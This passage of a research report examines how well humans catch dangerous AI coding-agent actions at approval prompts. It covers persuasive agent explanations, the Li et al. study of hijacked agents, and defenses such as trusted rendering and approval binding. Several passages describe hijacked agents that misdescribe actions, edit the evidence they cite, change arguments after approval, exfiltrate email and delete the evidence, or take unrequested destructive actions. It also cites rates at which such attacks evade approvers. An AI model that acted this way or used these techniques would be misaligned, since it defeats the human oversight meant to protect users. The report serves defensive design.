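If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused only six. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

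People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the people still answering after 50 may have been less careful from the start. The pop-up experiment is better evidence that repetition itself makes people do worse, because the researchers decided how many prompts each person saw first.

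The 13.6% probably understates how often developers would notice a dangerous request in their own work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose. When Busse and colleagues let participants earn a bonus of up to 50 cents and took it away after a wrong acceptance, the rate of wrong choices fell by 12 to 14 percentage points. Test settings also make people less cautious. Akhawe and Felt note that laboratory studies of similar Firefox SSL warnings had recorded click-through rates of 55% to 80%, compared with 33% in the field. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them because they felt safe there or wanted to complete the task. Developers also know their own projects, so a command that has nothing to do with the task should stand out more.

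Even if real developers caught dangerous requests three times as often as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half the classifier's rate. Some differences between the two groups would instead lower the developers' rate, since developers have deadlines and may have answered thousands of these prompts over many months.

The comparison with the classifier needs more caution than the human figure. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making its own product the default. The article gives no false refusal rate for either reviewer in this experiment, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which should make them the easiest kind for a classifier to catch. Even so, the gap is too wide for a moderately unfair test to explain.

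Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each session. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

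Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, despite the 13.6% catch rate. The experiment measured only how testers did at the fiftieth prompt of a session, which is a different situation from examining one important change. Every tester also saw the dangerous command itself, undisguised.

### What a 97% approval rate means

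Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it. Suppose two people each answer 10,000 prompts, 100 of them dangerous.

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 100 | 200 | 97% | 100% |
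| Person who refuses 3% at random | 3 | 297 | 97% | 3% |

An approval rate also depends on which prompts the software counts. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one website with a faulty certificate and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox remembers the exception and records one click-through in two warnings, or 50%. Chrome warns every time and records nine in ten for the same behaviour. Similarly, an agent's approval rate will fall if users give it standing permission for routine commands, even if they read the remaining prompts no more carefully. The rate for Claude Code rose from an earlier 93% to 97%, but the rise could reflect a better agent or a different mix of requests as easily as growing carelessness.

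The experiment gives a rough estimate of how often people refuse dangerous prompts. If they refuse 3% of ordinary prompts and 13.6% of dangerous ones, they are paying some attention, since they are about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous prompt. But their approval is weak evidence of safety. By Bayes' rule, it would lower a 1% probability of harm only to 0.89%. After 50 prompts, when people refuse about 5% of dangerous commands, approval would lower it only to 0.98%. These figures are approximate because they combine data from users at work and testers in a study.

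When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic interprets this as closer scrutiny. The rate shows that developers don't agree to everything an agent proposes, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice danger in a plan. People can reject a plan because they prefer another design or want to add a requirement, and such objections must be far more common for plans than for single file edits. Developers can also check a plan against what they want, which they know well. To compare attention to plans with attention to commands, a study would have to plant the same danger in both.

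### Developers' accounts and damaged files

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggests. Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 107 practitioners about permissions, in which respondents could choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think this last figure is probably too low because it was self-reported.

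About 77% of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64% said they look harder at unexpected ones. Such selective checking depends on prompts making dangerous requests easy to pick out. Only 32% said they check which file a request names, and 25% said they focus on the command or title. Someone who looks only at those parts could easily miss a harmful argument further along the line.

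Self-reports can be accurate. In the Android study, the share of survey respondents who said they looked at permissions matched the share the researchers saw looking. But that question was about one recent installation, and a question about general habits leaves more room for flattering answers. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task.

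In some public reports of agents misusing files, the user had little chance to notice the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 such reports, which ranged from wiped drives and leaked passwords to security flaws that had not yet caused harm. The user's review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, where the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that did not reveal what the command would do, with a few reports in both groups.

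When approval is automatic, users see no prompt. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session, so tedious prompts can still be the underlying reason that requests go unreviewed. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and catch rates measured in experiments don't apply to those sessions.

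In the 31 cases with uninformative prompts, closer reading might not have helped. Two of the example prompts displayed the real command. One was to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In the other, Codex had to replace one word in a file and asked permission to run a dense line of shell code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result.

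The researchers' classification has no category for a clear prompt that someone approved without reading. Such failures could be rare, or people may be reluctant to report damage they plainly authorised, so the reports are not evidence for or against the 13.6%. They show that closer attention would have addressed only part of the recorded harm, because many users had switched the prompts off and others could not interpret theirs.

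### Measuring the catch rate with planted requests

An organisation that relies on approval prompts can measure its own catch rate the way Anthropic's vendor did. Software occasionally shows the approver a dangerous command in place of a routine one, records the answer and ensures the dangerous command can never run. The software should tell the approver about the test straight afterwards, or someone who correctly refused may spend an hour investigating an agent that did nothing wrong. Refusals of ordinary prompts help estimate the false refusal rate, provided somebody checks whether those requests were harmless.

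Planting more test requests makes the measured catch rate more precise. With 100 planted requests and a true catch rate of about 14%, the measured rate will usually fall within seven percentage points of the truth. With 1,053, the margin is about two points. Showing that approvers are reliable takes more tests than showing that they are not. If people catch all of 300 planted requests, the organisation can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 1% of similar ones. Fifty developers who each received one a week would reach 300 in six weeks, but the group's result could hide one developer who approves everything.

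Planting dangerous requests also changes the attention it is meant to measure, because such requests become more common and approvers who know about the programme have a new reason to read. This is a benefit if the tests continue indefinitely, but an organisation that stopped after a month would have measured a level of attention it was no longer maintaining. Missing a test may also make approvers more careful. Busse and colleagues found that participants who lost a larger bonus at their first mistake made slightly fewer mistakes afterwards, though the correlation was weak (0.13).

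The meaning of the result depends on which commands the test uses. A command to erase an entire disk tests whether the approver is reading at all. A command to delete a live database that looks ordinary also tests whether the approver knows or checks what the database is. Approvers who catch the first command could still miss the second.

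## How the agent's stated reasons sway the person approving

An approver who is unsure about an ordinary-looking deletion will often see a reason beside it, written by the agent. Permission requests on phones have worked this way for more than a decade. The operating system writes the request, but the app's developer can add a sentence, which researchers call a rationale, explaining why the app needs access. iOS shows the rationale inside the system's own dialog, while on Android the developer can show it on a separate screen.

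### Reasons that apps give for their own requests

In 2014, soon after Apple introduced stated reasons in permission requests, Joshua Tan and colleagues tested their effect. *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) summarises the experiment: 772 smartphone users saw requests for six kinds of access and approved more of them when the request gave a reason, regardless of what the reason was.

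In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) measured how a stated rationale affects approval of Android permission requests. They built interactive copies of 30 apps and gave 473 people a goal to pursue in four of them, such as holding a conference call. Each app requested a permission, with or without a rationale, either at launch or when the person reached the feature that needed it. A rationale multiplied the odds of approval by 2.73. People approved 74% of requests that came at launch without a rationale. Multiplying those odds by 2.73 gives about 89%, so a one-sentence rationale removed more than half of the refusals. When the request included a rationale and also came when the person reached the feature, approval was 92%.

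When Elbitar and colleagues asked participants what the rationale had said, only 49% of the answers were at least partly right. About 37% of participants thought the operating system, rather than the developer, had written the rationale, which would give the developer's claim the authority of the phone. Users of coding agents could easily make the same mistake about the model's description of a command.

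A higher approval rate isn't necessarily bad. The researchers ran each app and inspected its code to find a plausible purpose for the access, and participants who saw the rationale better understood why the app wanted it. The explanation helps people who would otherwise have refused a useful feature out of confusion. But the experiment included no deliberately false rationales, so it can't show whether those would have worked as well.

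Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025), in *The Power of Words*, tested whether better reasons win more approvals by showing 960 people four rationales each, drawn from 320 wordings. Naming a specific purpose, such as scanning documents, did not raise approval significantly more than saying that the app needed access "to work correctly". Adding the promise "We do not collect or transfer any personal data outside your phone" multiplied the odds of approval by 1.43, enough to move a typical participant from about 64% to 72%, although participants could not check whether it was true. A sentence referring readers to a privacy policy made them feel better informed, even though it contained no link and no information about the permission.

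Berke and Johnson, who work at Google, found no effect from stated reasons. They asked 2,579 American Android users to imagine installing a wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-sharing app, each of which requested their location. The request gave no reason, an informative reason, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality") or one that mentioned advertising. Choices depended on the app, with 42.9% refusing the wallpaper app, which had no obvious need for their location, and 2.4% refusing the ride-sharing app. Immediately after the last request, only 32% could pick its reason from a list. Even among those who could, the researchers found no sign that the reason had affected their choices.

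Differences in design may explain the conflict. Participants in Elbitar's 2021 study saw some requests with a reason and some without, and answered questions about each permission before the request appeared, so they were more likely to notice a reason. Berke and Johnson chose kinds of app that people already understand, so a reason could add little. Both studies used mock requests that put nobody's real data at risk. Stating a reason can apparently raise approval substantially or not at all, but none of the three experiments that varied the reason's content found that a better explanation of the purpose increased approval.

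An agent's reasons could well be more persuasive than an app's. An app's developer writes one sentence in advance that every user sees, whereas an agent writes a new one for each action, usually after reading the user's instructions and files, so it can connect a deletion to the task the user set an hour earlier.

### People working with a hijacked agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what people notice when an attacker has compromised the agent they are working with. Each of 303 people did three of nine office and everyday tasks with an agent's help, on a realistic platform with working resources such as an email inbox and a set of CVs. Every task contained an attack. In one, hidden text in a CV inflated a candidate's qualifications, and the agent passed the inflated assessment on to the person hiring. In another, a planted document led a coding agent to recommend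 a malicious software package.

The researchers then asked whether the person had noticed anything unusual. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack, and counted it as identified only if the person could also describe what had gone wrong. They randomly assigned each participant one of three warnings:

- a static notice, shown once at the start
- a persistent reminder beside each of the agent's responses
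- an interactive alert, which interrupted the person when the agent produced suspicious output and required an acknowledgement

People shown the static notice perceived 8.6% of the attacks and identified 2.7%. The persistent reminder raised perception to 20.0%. The interactive alert, the strongest warning, raised perception to 25.0% and identification to 17.2%.

Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of users, but it is probably a share of tasks, because they also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, twice the overall rate of 14.1%. The paper also gives two incompatible sets of group sizes, roughly 100 people for each warning in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. The increase from 8.6% to 25.0% is large enough to hold under either interpretation, but smaller differences are less certain.

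The benefit of interrupting people varied widely between tasks.

| Task | What the attack made the agent do | Perceived with static notice | Perceived with interactive alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Use an odd spelling in a letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answer a question from the web | Stop searching and invent its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choose transport for a trip | Add $10 to a competitor's fare | 7.9% | 15% |
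| Review and answer email | Send private information to the attacker and delete the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. Someone who has just seen an alert can reread a short letter or check a citation, but has to consult another source to discover that a fare is wrong. The email task may be a different problem, because the agent deleted the messages that would have exposed it, so more effort would help little.

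Technical expertise did not help people notice attacks. With the static notice, IT professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and other participants 9.6%, and the professionals also did slightly worse with the other two warnings. None of the professionals noticed the malicious software package, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but take for granted how it works. The gaps are small enough to be chance, though, so they are weak evidence that expertise hurt. People who had rated themselves good at spotting AI errors noticed about as many attacks as people who hadn't.

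Many participants who missed an attack trusted AI more afterward, especially those who had seen the persistent reminder or the interactive alert. One IT professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The alert was meant to make users look harder, but this person apparently took it as evidence that the system was well guarded. An approval prompt could have the same effect if users take being asked as a sign that the program is careful about what it requests.

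The experiment tested deception across whole tasks, and nobody had to allow or refuse a particular action. Someone may approve an answer despite finding it slightly odd. A person who noticed nothing wrong in a finished report might also have refused a prompt to send data to a stranger. The interactive alert had an advantage that real products lack, because it appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and the researchers had planted every attack. A deployed alert would need a detector, which would miss some attacks and raise false alarms.

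### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

In Li's experiment, the agent's explanations were only one of several reasons people missed attacks. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, isolated the effect of the explanation. They showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice exam questions each, along with an AI's answer and a short argument for it. Ten of the answers were correct and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong and had persuasive explanations written by a language model. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

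People said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, they rated wrong answers 4.53 on average and right ones 4.59, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge instead, they rated wrong answers 4.47 on average and right ones 5.76.

The near-tie somewhat overstates how much a persuasive explanation sways people. People who spot an error tend to credit their own knowledge, so looking only at those who relied on the explanation leaves out many it failed to convince. Across all the questions, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones on a seven-point scale, so people could tell them apart a little, but not well enough to provide much protection.

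The type of question made a large difference.

| Questions | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

On hard questions, people also trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. They had little besides the argument to judge by, and a model can generate an argument for whichever wrong answer sounds more plausible than the truth. Approvers are in a similar position when a command is too complicated for them to read.

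The most effective explanations resembled expert writing. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. The top combination used step-by-step reasoning, citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, and its wrong answers scored 0.91 points above right ones. Chance probably accounts for part of that gap, because there were 126 combinations and only about 50 ratings of wrong answers for each. The general pattern is still a problem for approvers who watch for pushiness, because a hijacked agent could justify its request in the same dry, well-referenced style as a competent colleague.

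Fan and colleagues conclude that younger people, people with less education and people who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable. People aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, compared with 0.60 for people aged 45 to 54. The gap was 0.19 for people with some college education and 0.59 for those with a master's degree. The finding about prior trust is more ambiguous. People who strongly trusted AI rated wrong answers highly, at 4.61, but they rated right answers at 5.78, so they distinguished between the two better than most.

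Li and colleagues found the opposite for age and education. Participants under 35 perceived 9.4% of attacks, compared with 5.5% for older participants. People with a postgraduate degree perceived 4.6%, compared with 10.7% for everyone else. The tasks were different, and exam questions favour people with more schooling. An organisation can't use either result to pick approvers who will resist persuasion.

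Two features of Fan's design limit how far its results apply to approvals. Participants rated their trust and lost nothing if they were wrong. The survey also warned people who left the page and excluded nine who did so more than five times, which discouraged participants from looking anything up. The results therefore describe people who judge a claim only by what is on the screen. Many approvers do the same, although they could check the claim elsewhere.

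*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Anyone designing a security boundary should assume that a hijacked agent can be at least this persuasive.

This is still only indirect evidence about approvals. Whether to donate depends largely on a person's values, whereas a factual claim like "this database is a test copy" can be checked. Approvers also usually read only a line or two in a hurry, which gives a skilled persuader little opportunity to influence them.

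The agent may not need to be very persuasive. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so even the best argument could have changed their decision on only the remaining 14%. Persuasion matters most with a careful approver, who reads the reason and might otherwise have refused.

### When a reason makes checking cheaper

Researchers disagree about whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people work on three sets of problems with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

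In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they stand to gain, so overreliance is not inevitable. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the exit to a maze. Explanations could reduce how often people followed wrong advice, depending on how hard the maze was and how easy the explanation was to follow. People also relied less on wrong advice when they were offered more money for correct answers.

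The results are consistent once we separate how hard a task is from how hard its answer is to check. Finding the way through a large maze is slow, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it crosses a wall. Judging an argument for an answer to a hard medical question requires medical knowledge. This may be why explanations helped in mazes, while Fan's participants trusted wrong answers to hard questions more than right ones. Li's alerts also helped most in tasks where people could check the output quickly.

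Many of the reasons an agent gives at an approval prompt are more like the medical argument. "This is a test copy, so deleting it is safe" gives the approver a conclusion without a way to check it. A better reason would be "The file `databases.yml` lists this database under 'test'", because the approver can check the file. That might take 20 seconds, compared with several minutes to investigate the database from scratch.

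A security boundary must also guard against an agent that changes the evidence it cites, which the maze experiments did not test. The AI in those experiments could suggest a wrong route but could not move the walls. A coding agent can often edit the file it cites, and an attacker who hijacked it could have it change the label to "test" before asking for approval. The approver would then find the claim easy to check and approve the request, even though the live database was still at risk.

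### Telling a useful reason from a persuasive one

A useful reason helps the approver tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, while a merely persuasive reason makes both look safer. The approval rate can't show which kind the agent is giving, just as it can't show whether approvers read carefully. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous, and an organisation tries two ways of having the agent explain its requests.

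| | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Approval rate | Approved requests that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 40% | 10% | 89.7% | 0.67% |
| Persuasive reasons | 20% | 5% | 94.9% | 0.84% |
| Useful reasons | 60% | 5% | 94.5% | 0.42% |

Useful and persuasive reasons both halve false refusals, and users would probably welcome either. Overall approval rates differ by less than half a percentage point, but people approve twice as many dangerous requests when the reasons are persuasive. A company that judged its prompts by user satisfaction or refusal rates could adopt the persuasive style without noticing the harm.

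To measure how an agent's reason changes what people approve, researchers would need to show them dangerous and harmless requests, both with and without the reason, and record their decisions. Every task in Li's study contained an attack, so the results can't show how often people would suspect an honest agent. Fan's participants always saw an explanation, so nobody knows how they would have rated the answers without one.

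Berke and Johnson came closest, because they varied the stated reason for a location request from an app that needed the user's location and from a wallpaper app that did not. Honest disclosure did little to deter people from accepting the wallpaper app's request: 42.1% refused when told that their location would be used for advertising, compared with 40.9% when given no reason.

Telling the approver who wrote the reason may help a little. Elbitar and colleagues suggest putting the app's name in front of its rationale, and a coding tool could likewise print "The agent says" above a description. This would correct misunderstandings about who wrote the reason, but it probably wouldn't be enough, because most of Elbitar's participants already knew that the developer had written the rationale.

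Fan and colleagues propose that software look up every number and citation in an explanation and mark each as verified or unverifiable, though they have not tested this. This goes further than a label because it does some of the checking for the reader. But at an approval prompt, software could confirm that `databases.yml` lists the database under "test" without establishing whether the entry is true or whether the agent wrote it.

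Asking agents for more detailed reasons could make matters worse. A careful approver can check a reason that names a file and a line, but that detail also makes the reason look more authoritative to someone who checks nothing, and citations were among the most persuasive features in Fan's experiment. The detail protects the approver only if a person or program opens the source and the agent could not have altered it.

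## Showing the real action and tying the approval to it

Because an agent can misdescribe an action, software the agent does not control can generate the approval prompt from the tool call itself instead of the agent's account of it. This is called trusted rendering. It works only together with binding, which ensures that an approval permits only the exact action the approver saw. Without binding, an agent could show the approver a harmless action and then run a different one.

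Designers of digital signatures and bank payments worked on both problems long before AI agents existed.

### Seeing what you sign

A digital signature lets anyone check that a document has not changed since the owner of a secret key signed it. The signature covers the bits of the file, but the signer sees only a picture of the file and depends on the program that draws it. A macro (a small program inside a document) can change the picture after signing while the signature stays valid. Security engineers call the property that would rule this out "what you see is what you sign". Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits, only one possible representation of them.

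Malicious software on a home computer can alter a payment page, so banks often give customers a small device with its own screen for checking the payment. Hardware wallets, which hold cryptocurrency keys, work similarly. A protected chip sends the transaction details straight to the wallet's screen, without passing them through software on the computer that an attacker could have altered. Engineers call such a channel between trusted software and a person a trusted path. It doesn't protect someone who relies on another screen, as the Bybit signers reportedly did.

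Article 5 of the European Commission's *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires a payment provider to make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and to protect the displayed information from tampering. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to that amount and payee, and any change to either must invalidate it. Under this requirement, called dynamic linking, a thief who intercepts the code for a €200 payment to a plumber cannot use it to send €2,000 to somebody else.

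For a batch of payments, the code has to match only the total and the specified payees. Read literally, the rule would let two payees' amounts be swapped without invalidating the code. A single approval for twenty of an agent's actions could leave a similar gap. The EU is replacing the directive behind the rule, but Parliament had not yet voted on the new law in early November 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

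### Putting software between the agent and the action

Weng applies the signing principle to coding agents. Suppose the agent from the first section tries to delete the database. A separate program, the mediator, intercepts the tool call before it reaches the shell. The mediator works out what the command would do, writes the approval request based on that, and collects the developer's answer. If the developer approves, the mediator runs only the command it displayed. The agent's sentence about a leftover test copy can still appear, but only if it is labeled as unverified.

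Agents are a harder case than bank payments. In most approval systems for agents, the component that an attacker may have hijacked also writes the display. Several layers of encoding can also hide what a shell command does.

Weng calls the property that approvals should have Consent Integrity. It sets four conditions for every action with real consequences:

1. The mediator computes what the person sees from the action itself, never from the agent's narration.
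2. The display includes every fact that matters for security, even if the command disguises it. These facts include where data will go, whether the action runs code from the internet, reads passwords or destroys something irreversibly, and whether it gains extra privileges or writes outside the project.
3. The request and the answer travel over a trusted path, on which the agent can neither draw anything nor give the answer itself.
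4. No other action runs under the consent given for this one.

No software can fully meet the second condition, because no analyser can work out what every program will do. The standard example is a compiled program without its source code. Weng therefore defines a weaker condition that depends on the analyser used. The mediator must display every relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser cannot classify something, the mediator must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. The aim is to prevent silent approval bypasses, in which a dangerous action runs without the mediator having displayed the danger or marked the action.

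Weng's prototype removes padding from a command, undoes common encodings and opens any local script that the command would run. Opening the script helps with uninformative prompts such as `python3 setup.py`. In one test, the agent described its action as "Apply the recommended editor settings", while the mediator displayed a warning that the command would run code fetched from the network.

The prototype covers only part of the definition. It analyses commands, draws the request and binds the answer to the command, but Weng assumes that the trusted path exists and that the agent cannot bypass the mediator. If the agent could reach the shell directly, the first and fourth conditions would fail.

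Even a complete version could not establish whether the database is a test copy, because the command does not contain that fact.

### The cost of admitting ignorance

Weng tested the analyser on two public collections that other people had compiled for other purposes. GTFOBins catalogues ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng expanded it into 1,330 concrete commands. The other collection, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of normal use.

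| What the analyser did | Catalogued abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted and named a specific danger | 30.5% | About 9% |
| Prompted and marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let the command pass without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

Commands from tools on a trusted list can run without a prompt if the analyser finds nothing dangerous in them. All 133 abuses that passed without a prompt used a tool on this list. Most of the ordinary commands marked uninspectable were marked that way only because their tool was not on the list. Lengthening the list would reduce needless prompts but let more abuses through silently, and shortening it would do the reverse. Weng argues that a mediator that only examines commands as they arrive can adjust this trade-off but cannot eliminate it.

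Approvers learn little from a prompt alone, because ordinary commands triggered one slightly more often than abuses did (95.9% against 90.0%). If these rates held in practice, an approver who saw "uninspectable" should think an abuse slightly less likely than before. Prompts that name a danger are better evidence, since these appeared about 3.4 times as often for abuses as for ordinary commands. Approvers would benefit from treating the two kinds of prompt differently, although people who see hundreds of "uninspectable" prompts may stop reading both kinds.

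Neither percentage predicts what a developer would experience. The tldr collection covers 6,503 tools and gives an obscure tool the same weight as one people run all day, so the share of prompts in a normal session could be much lower than 95.9%. The 10.0% includes 85 commands that write to temporary folders and eight basic ones, such as creating a directory. Another 19 write files that do harm only if a later step uses them. Weng counts 21 as genuine gaps in the analysis, or 1.6% of the collection.

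The prototype let none of the 22 attacks that Weng wrote pass silently. An earlier version had also let none of its author's own attacks pass silently, yet it missed common abuses, and Weng advises readers to trust the 10.0% figure.

### When an approval counts as a second factor

Companies often compare an agent's approval prompt to two-factor authentication, in which a password alone is not enough to log in. Kodathala and colleagues derive a test from this comparison. If someone types a password and a one-time code into the same fake website, the thief gets both, so the second factor adds no protection. Likewise, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval and the approval is tied to exactly the action that runs.

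Typing "yes" in the agent's chat fails the first half of this test if the agent can write to the same chat. Moving the button to the user's phone solves that problem, but if the agent still writes the text above the button, the user is approving the agent's description, which may not match the real action. A one-time code fails the second half because the code isn't tied to a specific action.

The researchers built a system called Agent Step-Up that passes both halves. To make the $8,000 payment to a supplier, the agent sends the payment call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach in any other way. The gateway puts the call into a standard form and computes its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the payment changes. If the company's policy requires approval, the gateway gives the agent only a reference number.

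The owner then opens the approval page on a phone and sees a card generated from the stored call. If the owner approves, the phone signs the digest and the reference number with a passkey (a secret key that never leaves the device). The gateway checks the signature and runs the stored payment once. If the agent then submits a different account number, the digests do not match and the gateway runs nothing.

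Several features of the card counter tricks for disguising the action it shows. The title lists every recipient, and the card replaces long runs of invisible characters with a marker showing how many there were. Names that the agent chose for parts of the call appear in a separate area, so the agent cannot create a field called "Verified". The agent's explanation appears in a collapsed box labelled as untrusted.

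Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property of a protocol or finds an attack on it. The central result is that a payment runs only if the owner approved that payment. The proof needs three hypotheses:

- The owner decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the person holding the phone can register the first passkey for an account.
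- The page that displays the card is honest and asks the phone to sign the same action that it shows.

When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. Without the first, an agent can label a payment of 500 to an attacker "send 5 to alice", and an owner who reads only that label will sign the payment to the attacker. Without the second, the agent can register its own passkey and approve itself. The third, which is roughly the assumption that failed at Bybit, is necessary because a passkey signs a digest without showing what the digest represents.

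### What binding prevents

In four of the simulated attacks, the agent misbehaved only after getting a genuine approval. It changed the arguments, used the approval twice, extended a permission to a new recipient, or redirected a file path. All four attacks always succeeded when the approval named only the session or the run, and none succeeded against Agent Step-Up. Kodathala and colleagues say this result is expected, since an approval that names one exact action cannot authorise another. Unlike most other protections in this field, binding an approval to an exact action works even if the approver is tired or careless.

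Many tools for building agents do not fully tie an approval to the action the person approved. The researchers examined ten runtimes, which are software packages for building and running agents, and could measure this binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three bound the approval properly and one did so partly. In the other four, a program with access to the paused run, or a later piece of code in the chain, could change what ran after the person approved. In five mechanisms, an approved action ran twice if someone restored the run to an earlier state and resumed it. The study did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

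Existing designs show that an approval can be tied to a specific action. Google's protocol for payments by agents rejected every attack researchers tried against this link, and a Microsoft toolkit blocked any action that had changed since it was approved.

Systems often showed the action less reliably than they tied the approval to it. Google's sample payment card shows a name that the merchant chose, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same on screen. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool ask the user a question through a form. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both payments ran after the user's software answered "accept". The protocol's specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode, so anyone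 who uses forms for payments is partly at fault.

### What the approver gains from a trusted card

Neither Kodathala and colleagues nor Weng tested people. Kodathala and colleagues used approvers that were either language models or simple programs standing in for people, with error rates that the researchers chose. Weng measured only the analyser. The results that follow describe how much information a request contains and what a given type of approver would do with it. They don't show how many dangerous requests a developer would catch.

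The largest simulation used AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions. The researchers replayed 609 task-attack pairs, and in each one the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked. One simulated approver compared what it saw with the user's task, and another believed the agent's text whenever that text was on screen.

| What the prompt showed | Attacks that succeeded: approver who compares | Attacks that succeeded: approver who trusts the narration |
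|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Only the payee and the amount | 5% | 18% |
| The trusted card and the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| The trusted card alone | 3% | 5% |

The trusted card reduced successful attacks from 54% to 3% for the approver who compared. The remaining 3% were all actions that the policy allowed without asking anyone. The card didn't help the approver who trusted the agent's explanation until the researchers removed that explanation from the screen. Labelling the explanation as untrusted made no difference because this approver was a program designed to always believe it. Real people probably fall between these two approvers, and the experiments in the previous section suggest that many rely heavily on a plausible explanation when the subject is difficult.

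Showing only the payee and amount that the European rule requires suits a bank transfer better than an email. In a test where the agent described its actions honestly, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with this partial display and 6% with the full card. The approver in that test read only the most prominent parts of the card, and the partial display omitted an email's extra recipient or altered text.

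The experiment with language models relied on fewer assumptions about the approver. Fifteen models from nine companies each judged 23 dangerous requests, including the blind-copy email described earlier, and 11 harmless ones. One model approved that email when shown the agent's description because "The action matches the user's request exactly", then refused it when shown the card because of a recipient "the user never requested". Both judgements were sensible given what the model was shown.

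The models caught 30% of the dangerous requests with the agent's description and 98% with the card. When the agent had added a recipient, lied about the action or hidden part of it behind padding, they caught none of the requests from the description and all of them from the card. With the card, they did worst (88%) when the agent had replaced a detail with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The card displays the wrong number in such a case, but the approver may not notice that it is wrong.

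By the earlier calculation, a model's approval based on the description would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.7%, while approval based on the card would lower it to about 0.02%. These figures depend on 23 attacks that the researchers wrote themselves, and other attacks could be harder to spot.

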